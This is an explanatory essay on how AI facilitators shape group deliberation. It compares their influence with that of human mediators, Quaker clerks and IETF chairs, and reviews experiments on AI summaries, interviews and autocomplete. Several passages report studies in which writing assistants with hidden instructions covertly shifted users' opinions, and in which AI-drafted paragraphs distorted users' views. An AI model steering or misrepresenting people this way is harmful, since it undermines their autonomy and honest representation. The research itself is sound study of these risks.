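# How Much an AI Facilitator May Influence a Group That Is Seeking Consensus

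## What an AI facilitator does and where its influence enters

An AI facilitator is a language model that helps a group deliberate. It may ask members for their views, summarise what they said, read the summary back to them for correction, or propose wording that all of them could accept. Some professional facilitators already use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to summarise participants' opinions and sort ideas into themes. Researchers have also built systems that write a statement on a group's behalf, show it to the members and revise it based on their comments.

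Organisers want an AI facilitator to bring out what a group's members think. The members' opinions reach the final statement only after the facilitator has selected from them and reworded them, and the members then judge the facilitator's wording. If they agree, their agreement may come partly from what they contributed and partly from how the facilitator drafted the statement. The effect of the drafting is a form of machine influence, which is any difference in the group's statement, its decision or its members' opinions that is due to the facilitator and not to the participants. Machine influence is called steering when it pushes a result in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it.

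### Deliberation, facilitation and agreement

People deliberate when they exchange reasons before forming a judgement or making a decision together. *Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018), the introduction to a handbook on the subject, defines deliberation minimally, as communication in which people weigh their preferences, values and interests on a matter that concerns them all. It contrasts deliberation with aggregation, the counting of votes, though most democracies use both. People discuss, agree where they can, and vote on what remains.

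Facilitation is harder to define. For *Facilitation in the AI Era*, Beacock and Saltz (2025) interviewed 22 professional facilitators on six continents on behalf of Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, and found no definition that all of them shared. Some facilitators take an active role, like a conductor; others enforce the rules, like a referee; others see their task as "holding" the group while it works. They did agree that most of the job is design, done before the group meets. Much of an AI facilitator's influence will likewise come from choices people made before the discussion starts.

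Consensus means agreement that all or nearly all members can accept, even if it is not everyone's first choice. Bächtiger and colleagues recount that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas at first set a higher standard, describing public debate as aiming at rational agreement on the general interest. Joshua Cohen also made reasoned consensus the aim of ideal deliberation, but accepted from the start that a group might fail to reach it and should then vote. Later writers kept consensus as the goal only where people's interests and values are compatible. Where these conflict, they think good deliberation makes the conflict clear and looks for a fair compromise. A facilitator that presses every group towards agreement would therefore follow only part of the current ideal of deliberation.

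Common ground is a weaker notion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A group statement, which is a text presented as expressing what a group thinks, can set out common ground as a shared value or record that the members agree on one point and disagree on another.

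### Why organisers turn to language models

The most obvious reason to use an AI facilitator is cost. Most groups that meet to decide something have no facilitator, and Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, note that hiring one is often infeasible because of expense and logistics. Another reason is speed. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements, took seconds where human mediators took several minutes.

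AI facilitators are also attractive because of their scale, which bears on an old problem in democratic theory that the political scientist James Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (2020), Fishkin argues that familiar institutions that secure any two of political equality, deliberation and mass participation lose the third. A random sample of citizens can deliberate as equals, but most of the population doesn't take part. Open public meetings combine deliberation with participation, but the people who come are unrepresentative. A national vote gives everyone an equal say, but a single voter has little reason to spend weeks studying the question. Fishkin proposes a national holiday on which citizens deliberate in hundreds of thousands of small groups. This would need far more moderators than anyone could easily supply,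 which is why Fishkin is interested in an automated one.

Writing the group's statement is a separate job from running its discussions, and it too quickly exceeds human capacity. Tessler and colleagues point out that the Habermas Machine was tested on groups of up to five, where human mediators can still compete with it, but that no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. In their sketch of how a machine might do so, a hundred tables of ten residents each produce a statement, the machine combines these statements ten at a time, and then it combines the ten results. Participants could inspect the text at every level. However, a resident's reason could be lost in any of the three rounds of machine drafting, and one lost at the table cannot return later unless somebody notices that it is missing.

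The facilitators who spoke to Beacock and Saltz were less enthusiastic about saving time. Many welcomed a model that could sort thousands of public submissions. But in a face-to-face process, they thought the result often lasted because people had done the slow work of listening and changing their minds, so reaching the same text faster might produce a weaker agreement.

### The process, step by step

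Systems differ in detail, but a process that leads to a written group statement usually runs as follows.

1. **Collect views.** Each participant answers an open question, often in private, and gives reasons.
2. **Write a draft.** The model turns the answers into a statement, or into several rival statements.
3. **Choose a draft.** If there are several, participants rank them, or the system predicts how each participant would rank them. An aggregation rule then turns the individual rankings into one winner.
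4. **Ask for confirmation or correction.** Participants see the chosen draft and comment on it. This is the critique round.
5. **Revise.** The model rewrites the statement in the light of the comments, and the group may choose among drafts again.
6. **Stop.** Somebody, or some rule, ends the process and treats the current text as the group's statement.

An AI can influence a group before there is any draft. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had some participants talk with a chatbot for seven minutes before meeting their group. They instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and help people examine their own reasoning. Participants who used it tended to change their opinions before the group discussion, while those in the comparison conditions changed theirs afterwards. It seems that questions alone can change the opinions a facilitator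 later summarises.

A live facilitator instead takes part in a running chat, and its main choice is when to speak. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, three-person groups discussed which of three job candidates to hire while software checked the chat every ten seconds for new messages. A model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or arguing for an alternative. If the best score exceeded 70, a model wrote the message. Facilitated groups agreed on the right candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for unfacilitated groups, although the model was not told which candidate was right. An AI facilitator can therefore have a large influence on a group and still help its members use what they already know.

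An AI facilitator can also steer a group without anyone intending it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money among charities. The facilitators did not significantly raise consensus, but they did change how groups divided the money. One facilitator, running on Google's Gemini 2.5, increased the relative share of an animal-welfare charity compared with human-only groups. The researchers trace such shifts to actions as simple as summarising.

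### Five residents and two accurate summaries

An invented example shows how a summary could do that. Five residents of a town discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. Three are in favour and two are against, and each gives a one-sentence reason.

| Resident | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | For | "Sixteen-year-olds can work and pay tax, so they should have a say in where the money goes." |
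| Ben | For | "Young people will live longest with what we decide now." |
| Carla | For | "I'm for it, as long as schools teach how government works first." |
| Dev | Against | "Most people of 16 would vote the way their parents or teachers do." |
| Elsa | Against | "The vote should come at 18, along with the other duties of an adult." |

A facilitator could write what may be called the majority summary:

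> Most of the group supports votes at 16. Supporters point out that 16-year-olds can work and pay tax and will live longest with today's decisions, and one of them wants schools to teach how government works first. Two members remain unconvinced.

Or it could write the split summary:

> The group disagrees about whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote. Two members oppose the change. One expects 16-year-olds to vote as their parents or teachers do, and the other wants voting to begin at 18, along with the other duties of an adult. Three members are in favour, one of them only if schools first teach how government works.

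Every sentence in both summaries is true according to the table. But a councillor would probably think the town was ready for the change after reading only the majority summary, and not ready after reading only the split summary.

The summaries differ partly in whose reasons they leave out. The majority summary omits Dev's and Elsa's, and the split summary omits Amira's and Ben's. These omissions are failures of fidelity, which is how accurately a text conveys what each participant said. A summary can be true throughout and still have poor fidelity for two of the five participants.

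Even with the missing reasons restored, the summaries would not be equivalent, because wording and order also affect the impression they give. "Most" and "disagrees" both describe a count of three to two. Unlike "oppose", "remain unconvinced" suggests that Dev and Elsa might change their minds. Carla's condition seems like a sensible detail when it follows two arguments in favour, but like a sign that the majority is divided when it comes last.

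Suppose the facilitator drafts a statement that all five could sign: "We agree that young people need better teaching about government before any change to the voting age." Only Carla mentioned schools. Dev might well accept the sentence because it addresses the worry that young voters are easily led, and Elsa might see no harm in it. This is adding, the hardest form of influence to judge. Tessler and colleagues observe that finding common ground often takes a new framing that simply combining the original opinions would not produce, and they can imagine a machine proposing plans that no participant had raised. A mediator who could never add anything would be of little use to a divided group. But the sentence about schools is a proposal, and it reports the residents' views only if they adopt it. It also doesn't answer the question they came to discuss. Tessler and colleagues warn that, in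 large groups, a system that optimises for approval may produce short, bland statements.

Timing also matters. If the residents see the majority summary before they read one another's reasons, Dev and Elsa learn that they are outnumbered before they learn why the others disagree with them. Several facilitators in the Jigsaw study worried that live summaries could bias reactions or steer outcomes in this way, and they wanted participants to be able to endorse or challenge the text. Some also described slowing a group down so that it didn't decide too soon.

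Finally, someone has to decide when the group has agreed. "All or nearly all" doesn't settle whether there is consensus when four of the five members accept the sentence about schools and Elsa does not. The group could issue its statement today if four were enough, but would have to revise the draft if the rule required all five. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the researchers fixed the number of rounds in advance, one for opinions and one for critiques. Such a limit is easy to apply, but reaching it doesn't show whether the members had finished objecting.

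### Why no facilitator can have zero influence

Printing the five sentences without a summary would reduce the facilitator's influence but not remove it, because one sentence still has to come first. This works tolerably well with five residents. With a thousand, hardly anyone reads to the end, and those who do must form their own summary. A bare list also does not describe what the group as a whole thinks. Any shorter text that does must select among the opinions, and the opinions themselves do not determine how to select.

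Taking a vote does not remove a facilitator's influence, because the result can depend on how the votes are counted. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank them *a*, *b*, *c*; two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*; one ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. If the option with the most first places wins, *a* wins with four. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, the same rankings make *b* the winner by nine points to eight. Bächtiger and colleagues remark that even in a referendum, the people who word the question have more power than the people who answer it.

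Revel and Pénigaud conclude that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, and that polls, votes and machine-written syntheses can offer only "reasonable representations" of one. Some statements are still better than others, because on their account a reasonable representation must reflect what people think, change when their views change, and remain open to correction. A text reporting four supporters among the five residents would be wrong under every procedure. The evidence allows both the majority summary and the split summary, and the facilitator's influence lies in which of them the residents see.

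The remaining questions are what kind of influence a facilitator has, how much it has, and who controls it. Researchers cannot tell from a single statement how much the facilitator influenced it, because there is no neutral version to compare it with. They have to compare results from the same task with and without a facilitator, with a human in place of the AI, or with the same opinions given to the model in a different order. Several parties share control over the influence. The residents can correct a draft if someone asks them to. The organiser writes the question, the model's instructions and the rule for stopping. The company that trained the model may have unintentionally made it more likely to open with "most" than with "disagrees".

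## How human facilitators influence groups

Human facilitators already do much of what an AI facilitator does, so their influence is a natural standard for judging an AI's. They have long restated what people said, asked whether the restatement was right, and corrected it until the speakers accepted it. These procedures can all be called reflect-and-confirm, but they differ in who writes the text and in how a participant who dislikes it can block it.

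### Who writes the text and who can stop it

The psychologists Carl Rogers and Richard Farson described the simplest version of restatement in *Active Listening* (1957). The listener rephrases the speaker's meaning and feelings, and the speaker says whether the listener has understood. The mediators Gary Friedman and Jack Himmelstein teach a stricter routine called looping. The mediator restates a party's view, asks whether the restatement is right, and keeps trying until the party says yes. Each party can therefore veto the mediator's restatement of their own views.

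However, a party can confirm a restatement that omits part of what they said. Vague wording is easy to confirm because it contains less to reject. Coben, a law professor and mediator, describes how mediators in employment disputes turn a demand for $100,000 into a request for substantial compensation, and an ultimatum that an alleged harasser be fired into a wish for "consequences for unacceptable workplace behavior". Someone who wants $100,000 does want substantial compensation and would probably confirm the phrase, even though it leaves out the figure.

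Quakers, who make decisions without voting, apply reflect-and-confirm to a whole group. A clerk listens to the discussion, writes a minute and offers it to the meeting. Quakers in Britain's *General counsel on church affairs* sets out that the minute is only a draft until the meeting accepts it, and that clerks should avoid writing it up afterwards for a later meeting, which different people may attend. *Who can make a good clerk?*, from the Quaker study centre Woodbrooke, also gives the meeting control of both the decision and its wording.

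The clerk still has a lot of influence, because the clerk decides when the meeting is ready for a minute and what the first version says. Quakers in Britain therefore advise clerks to be wary of making their own views known, and to have someone else act as clerk if they are deeply involved in a decision. Clerks should not take silence for consent, and after a disagreement they should give those who objected time to say whether they can now accept the minute. A lone objector cannot easily block the minute, though, because members should be reluctant to prevent one that the general body of the meeting feels is right. Quakers accept this restraint because they believe they are seeking God's will together, which they see as the difference between their method and secular consensus, and five residents arguing about the voting age would not have that reason to defer.

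At Camp David in September 1978, the United States controlled the drafting and had its own interests in the outcome. Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt soon stopped speaking to each other, and President Jimmy Carter took proposals from one to the other, according to *Jimmy Carter's Handwritten Notes About a "Framework for a Settlement..."* on DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site. American officials wrote drafts, including one by Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, that appears in *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Both sides worked from a single negotiating text, and according to *"Getting Control" at Camp David (June–September 1978)*, a set of notes on the summit, Carter kept control of the document on which all changes were made.

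In The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace*, Carter's adviser William Quandt recalls that Begin knew Carter was closer to Egypt's position on borders, East Jerusalem and the West Bank. But Begin and Sadat each had a veto and legal advice, which participants in a public consultation rarely have. Either leader could stop the text by refusing to sign it, and they signed only after several rounds of revision. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records a tense meeting on the last day, when the Israeli delegation's legal adviser was still discussing the wording of an American letter with Carter.

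In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, the chair of a working group can declare "rough consensus" while somebody still objects. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) says that the group must have honestly considered the objection, and that the objector must get a reasoned explanation of why the group will not accommodate it. A hundred supporters do not outweigh five people whose technical objection nobody has answered, and anyone who thinks the chair has judged wrongly can appeal.

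Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion without a formal count. Resnick warns that the wording and order of the questions can have "huge effects" on the hum. People raise minor dislikes when asked whether everyone is happy with an option, but tend to raise only serious objections when asked whether anyone cannot live with it. Resnick also does not count people who have given up arguing as agreeing. By this standard, a facilitator who wears down the last objector has not produced consensus, even if nobody speaks against the final text.

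### How much human facilitators steer

Rules like these matter because facilitators can have a large effect on groups. In São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off central Africa, citizens met in groups across the country to discuss its economic priorities. The organisers assigned discussion leaders to groups at random, and Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied the leaders' influence in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*. Some leaders ran more than one group, and groups with the same leader resembled one another more than other groups did. Differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

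Opinions also moved towards those of the leaders. This finding is less certain, because the researchers recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the discussions, when the groups might have influenced the leaders. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, think this unlikely, since it would require leaders who were both very influential and very easily influenced. Their experiment avoids the problem by scripting the moderators' opinions.

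The participants were 107 students on a politics course at Yale, who did not know they were in a study. In 24 small groups, they discussed two questions about how the course would assess them, and then voted by secret ballot. The result was binding on the whole class. A graduate student moderated each group, using a randomly assigned script. Neutral moderators read short statements that expressed no opinion. The others argued briefly for one option at the start, middle and end, and could nod or shake their heads as students spoke.

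| Moderator's script | Voted for one short and one long paper, over three short papers | Voted for a midterm and a final, over one cumulative exam |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 94% |
| Argued against this option | 3% | 74% |
| Argued for this option | 38% | 100% |

In both votes, a moderator who argued for the less popular option took about 20 percentage points from the popular one. Moderators who argued for the popular option had less effect, but they had few votes left to win.

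These figures are rough. Spada and Vreeland analyse the 107 students as separate cases, but each moderator addressed a whole group whose members then influenced one another, so the experiment provides less information than 107 independent cases would. The scripts also gave reasons, such as that three papers need three different ideas, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the moderator's authority from the effect of the arguments. A student who changed sides because of a good argument was deliberating properly. On the other hand, real moderators may have more influence, because they have more freedom than the moderators in the experiment, who complained that the script paralysed them. One of the researchers watched moderators of public budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, warn that people who criticised the city government would get no city funding for their projects.

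Some of the Yale groups also had to give everyone a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. In the vote on papers, this rule alone increased support for the less popular option by 17 points, nearly as much as a partisan moderator did, but it had no significant effect in the vote on exams. If the first result is sound, a facilitator can substantially change a decision just by giving quiet members a turn, which few people would regard as manipulation.

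Other studies have found no such influence. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters in Tanzania to discuss how to use the country's new natural gas reserves. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight of the revenue and for selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home. The researchers found no evidence that facilitators affected these results. Spada and Vreeland also cite an experiment in which active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed their views, produced no robust differences in opinion. It seems plausible that facilitators steer groups less when they keep their opinions to themselves, though these studies differ from the one in São Tomé in many other ways.

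Comparing facilitators with one another also cannot detect an influence that all of them share. Spada and Vreeland suspect that there may be one. Laboratory discussion groups, which have no moderator, tend to move towards more extreme opinions, while groups in Deliberative Polls, which have trained moderators, do not. Professional moderators are often trained in conflict resolution and may prefer agreement, even when they have no opinion on the question being discussed.

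Facilitators can also steer a group toward a particular outcome without stating an opinion. *Selective Facilitation* (Greatbatch and Dingwall, 1989) examines thirteen minutes of a British divorce mediation, one of 45 taped sessions from three mediators. The couple, Paul and Hazel, owned two houses. Paul wanted to sell both so that each could buy somewhere new, while Hazel wanted to stay in the family home with their two children. The mediator twice suggested that Paul take the second house, which the couple rented out, but never explored a sale. When Paul persisted, she told him that he was "not proposing to take their home away", meaning the children's home, and he could hardly contradict her.

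The mediator then asked Hazel, but not Paul, whether she was willing to start the agreed child support and leave the houses for later. Hazel said yes, and the mediator offered to send them both a written summary. Paul agreed that a letter might help, but he did not agree to the plan.

Greatbatch and Dingwall call this selective facilitation, meaning that the mediator creates chances to discuss the outcome she favours and withholds chances to discuss the one she doesn't. In her remark about the children's home, she used the reflect-and-confirm form, restating Paul's position and waiting for him to confirm it. If anyone had challenged her, she could have replied that she was only summarising. The researchers report similar conduct throughout their recordings, but they do not claim that Paul and Hazel would have settled differently if the mediator had explored a sale, which a single session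 could not show.

### Whether a mediator can be neutral

Mediators had argued about neutrality for years before these recordings. Greatbatch and Dingwall quote Jay Folberg's view that "ultimate authority in mediation belongs to the parties themselves". But a mediator who stays neutral between unequal parties may let the stronger one dictate the terms. John Haynes therefore accepted that a mediator might have to strengthen the weaker spouse, or act forcibly to protect a child. Marian Roberts tried to separate impartiality in running the process from neutrality about its outcome, yet still expected mediators to advise weaker parties against "patently unjust" settlements.

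Critics saw this discretion as dangerous. Martha Fineman argued that mediation is harder to resist than a court because the sources of its power are hidden. Kandel, reviewing the debate over custody mediation, describes the fear that without lawyers or formal procedure, the stronger parent and an "even more powerful mediator" will manipulate the weaker parent. *Family mediation* (2010), a review of the field, reports that mediators found it easier to remain impartial about property and money than about where children should live. In Paul and Hazel's case, these subjects overlapped because the property was the children's home.

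Mediators also disagree about whether they may propose terms. Marcum contrasts facilitative mediators, who make no recommendations and leave the parties to devise their own solutions, with evaluative mediators, whose approach is modeled on judges' settlement conferences. A suggestion from the person running the talks carries extra weight, which is a good reason for restraint. But parties who will not speak to each other may never find terms both could accept on their own, and at Camp David the American drafts gave the two sides something to amend.

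A ban on proposals would not have protected Paul much, because his mediator presented her suggestions as possibilities and could have steered the conversation through questions alone. People can at least reject an open proposal. Greatbatch and Dingwall see nothing inherently wrong with pressing for a particular kind of settlement. They object when the parties cannot see the pressure, or when the mediator chooses the goal personally and is not accountable to anyone for it. They also suggest that people who did not freely choose their mediator need more protection than those who did. These criteria seem a better test than neutrality, because they allow for the deliberate influence that good facilitators use. For example, some of the practitioners Beacock and Saltz interviewed play devil's advocate, or give a group small tasks so that its members get used to working together.

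### Whether human steering excuses machine steering

One could argue from such evidence that since people accept human facilitators, who also steer groups, they should accept an AI facilitator that steers no more than a human would. The comparison with humans is right, because it would be unreasonable to reject a machine for having any measurable influence when a few scripted remarks from a graduate student could move a fifth of the votes. Google DeepMind's researchers made this comparison directly when they tested the Habermas Machine against human mediators. For a group that cannot afford a facilitator, the fair comparison is with an unaided discussion, which its most talkative member may dominate.

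But people who accept human facilitators don't accept everything those facilitators do. Quakers and the IETF have rules that constrain whoever drafts or declares the result. Spada and Vreeland regard the influence they measured as a weakness that interest groups could exploit. They recommend warning participants about it, finding out moderators' preferences in advance, pairing moderators with opposing views, and assigning moderators at random. If steering by human facilitators is a fault to be limited, the fact that humans do it cannot justify letting an AI do it too.

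The argument also overlooks what happens when one model facilitates thousands of groups. Suppose that *n* groups discuss the same national question, and that each facilitator shifts support for a proposal by some amount. Across all possible facilitators the shifts average zero, with a standard deviation of σ. If the shifts of any two facilitators have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average shift over all the groups is:

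σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With 1,000 groups and a σ of 10 percentage points, the national average is typically wrong by about 0.3 points if the facilitators err independently (ρ = 0), because most of the shifts cancel out. If a single model runs every group and shifts each by the same amount (ρ = 1), the typical error remains 10 points. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves an error of about 3 points, ten times as large as with independent facilitators.

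Copies of one model are likely to err together more than human facilitators do, and this undermines two of the safeguards just described. Random assignment and opposing pairs work because different moderators' biases can offset each other, which cannot happen between identical copies with identical instructions. Human facilitators can also err together, since they share training, and Spada and Vreeland note that organisers often recruit them from local civic organisations with interests of their own. A model's influence, in turn, will vary with the topic, the participants' words and the organiser's instructions.

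Correlated error matters most when someone combines the groups' results, or when many communities rely on the same model and all lose the same kind of reason. It matters much less to five residents settling a local question, because if a human facilitator misleads them, an opposite mistake in the next town does not help them. A consistent error is also easier to find and correct than a thousand different ones. Researchers can give a model the same opinions repeatedly and compare the drafts, which nobody could do with Paul and Hazel's mediator. A developer who finds a bias can then try to correct it in every copy. Researchers cannot rerun the participants as they can the model, so they still need experiments to learn how a biased draft affects a group.

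Participants are also less able to allow for a machine's bias than a human's. Begin knew which way Carter leaned and could take that into account when he read the American drafts. A resident reading a model's summary does not know which way the model leans, and may not know what instructions the organiser gave it. Humans also conceal their aims, and Paul may never have realised what his mediator was doing, but people have far more practice judging each other's motives than judging a model's tendencies.

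Finally, a human facilitator can have a standing in the community that a model lacks. Ni Shuilleabhain (2026), in *Reflections from the Chair*, describes chairing Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss, whose 99 members met between May 2022 and January 2023. In Ireland, the head of government nominates the chair, who represents the assembly's recommendations to politicians. This assembly also streamed all its sessions live. Members who felt misrepresented knew whom to hold responsible. With an AI facilitator, a named person or organisation has to take on that responsibility. But a facilitator can also use standing to pressure people, as happened in Porto Alegre. A model has no funding to withhold from its critics, although the authority that uses it may.

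## Collecting each participant's views

What participants tell an AI facilitator depends partly on how much help they get with answering. At one extreme, participants write their opinions without help. At the other, an AI agent writes an opinion for somebody who isn't there. In between, a model may interview participants, suggest words as they type, or restate their views and ask whether the restatement is right.

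### Writing alone

An opinion written without help is the best record an organiser can get of what a participant chose to say, and anyone can check a later summary against it. But the organiser still chooses the question, and answering it can change the participant's opinion. In the experiment by Li and colleagues on reflection before group discussion, some participants spent seven minutes writing alone, without a chatbot, about what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Afterwards they held slightly more extreme positions than people who had watched an unrelated video, and they rated their understanding of the policy lower. The first result was only just statistically significant. The researchers connect it with the theory that people who reason alone mostly find arguments for what they already believe.

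### An interview that suggests no answers

Li and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to compare writing alone with having a conversation. They recruited 1,173 people in the United States, who formed 391 groups of three. Each participant read a short factual introduction to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some Medicaid recipients to work, volunteer or study, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Participants were then randomly assigned to watch the video, write alone or talk with a chatbot for seven minutes, with all three members of a group doing the same task. Finally, each group discussed its policy for ten minutes in a text chat with no AI present.

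The chatbot was not allowed to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise a participant's stance, try to make anyone less extreme, or invent counterarguments simply to challenge people. It had to keep its replies to two or three sentences, and it told participants who wanted facts to look them up. However, it could point out assumptions and introduce a competing consideration when that seemed helpful. In the last two minutes, it was supposed to move towards summarising the participant's view. A chatbot that follows these rules has no conclusion to promote, but it still chooses which assumptions to question.

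The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme that political scientists first developed for parliamentary debates. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had written alone. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement. The chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.38 standard deviations in groups whose members disagreed at the start, and close to zero in the 88 groups without opposing views.

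The index measures whether people respond to one another, how fully they justify their demands, whether they appeal to the common good, how respectfully they treat other groups, demands and counterarguments, and whether they try to build agreement. It doesn't measure whether their reasons are true, or whether a message expresses what its writer thinks. It also favours compromise, since a message that makes a mediating proposal gets two points for "constructive politics", while one that only defends a position gets none. If Elsa only argued to the other residents that voting should begin at 18, she would get no points on this dimension, however good her argument was.

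The scoring is also open to question because the same model, Google's Gemma 4, interviewed the participants and later rated their discussions. It may have given higher scores for habits it had encouraged. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the groups similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88. When people rated a sample of 108 messages, their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, but the two sets of scores for respect for groups were almost uncorrelated. The chatbot probably improved the discussions modestly, but the evidence is weaker on which aspects it improved.

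The following figures show how far the interview brought changes of opinion forward.

| Task before the discussion | Changed their level of agreement during the task | Switched between for, neutral and against during the task | Average movement by the end of the discussion, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 |
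| Talking with the chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 |

By the end, participants in all three conditions had moved about equally far, and the direction did not differ either. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. That is reasonable for a process in which people then talk to each other. But some systems draft a statement directly from private answers, and in those systems the changes an interview had caused would go straight into the draft.

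### Suggested wording

A model can influence an answer more directly by suggesting how to continue it. Later work builds on an experiment that Jakesch and colleagues (2023) reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 autocomplete assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

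Other people then labelled each sentence by the opinion it expressed. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided ones to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The difference in written opinion was about half a standard deviation. Convenience explained some of this difference, since people who finished quickly were more affected. But those who spent four to six minutes writing still differed by 0.34 standard deviations. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

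The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The effects on survey answers (*d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and *d* = 0.19 for the critical one) were less than half the effect on the writing. A statement drafted from the posts would therefore have exaggerated how far participants' opinions had moved.

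*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people. In the first, GPT-3.5 offered suggestions that favoured standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, participants who received them ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote unaided. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less, so the information in the suggestions cannot account for the whole shift.

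The second experiment used GPT-4 and four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those of unaided writers did not move. Telling people about the bias, whether beforehand or afterwards, made no difference. Most did not notice it. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions considered them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shifts may have faded.

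In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how an opinionated writing assistant influences what people write. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with or without the assistant. Suggestions tended to arrive before writers had worked out what they wanted to say, so writers asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, and often they did, rather than what they thought. One participant said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not otherwise have come to mind. Another disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and wrote rebuttals to it, so even the rejected suggestions set the topic. Writers felt in control throughout because they could refuse any suggestion, even though they could not choose which ideas the assistant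 offered.

An honest organiser would not tell an assistant to take sides, so these experiments are better evidence of what suggestions can do than of what they usually do. But an assistant can influence what people write without such instructions. Suppose Dev has just typed "I'm against votes at 16 because" and an assistant with no agenda suggests "young people lack experience". Dev might well agree and write about experience, and the group might never hear his actual worry, that 16-year-olds would vote as their parents or teachers do.

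### A restatement that the person confirms

Another approach is to interview participants and then apply reflect-and-confirm to each one separately. An early example with a language model is the "moral graph" study by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted to find out which values should guide a chatbot's answers to contentious questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Their 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation.

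GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it could ask what good thing they wanted to protect, when they had lived by that value, or whom they admired for living by it. It kept asking what the person paid attention to when making such choices. It then used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which participants could edit until they were satisfied. 97% of participants ended up with a card.

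The researchers then had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person in the story had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew a link from the first value to the second. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links, and 89% of participants thought their own value's position in it was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that they did not know how far a convincing story could sway people.

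The interview itself has an influence, because its rules determine what counts as an answer. A participant who began with a demand about abortion law ended with a card about how to treat a person facing a choice. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they think many value conflicts are illusory and disappear once people consider what is behind their slogans. Participants whose first replies were ideological also felt as well represented by their cards as anyone else. This approach may be right for guiding a chatbot, but a group deciding on a law needs to know who wants the law changed, and an interview that turns every demand into a value removes that information. Mediators' vaguer paraphrases of a party's demands have the same drawback.

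There is now good evidence that people approve texts that misrepresent them, so the confirmation step may miss such losses. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain for their views on political proposals. Each participant gave a rating from 0 to 100, some bullet points and a full paragraph. One of three widely used models (Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek) then wrote a paragraph from one of these inputs, and the participant edited it until they thought it reflected their opinion. None of the models was told to take a side.

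Participants edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. But on 100-point scales, readers who did not know the source of the paragraphs rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic than writers of the unassisted versions, and also less angry. The pattern was similar for all three models. The distortions were about half as large when the model worked from a participant's full paragraph as when it had only a rating.

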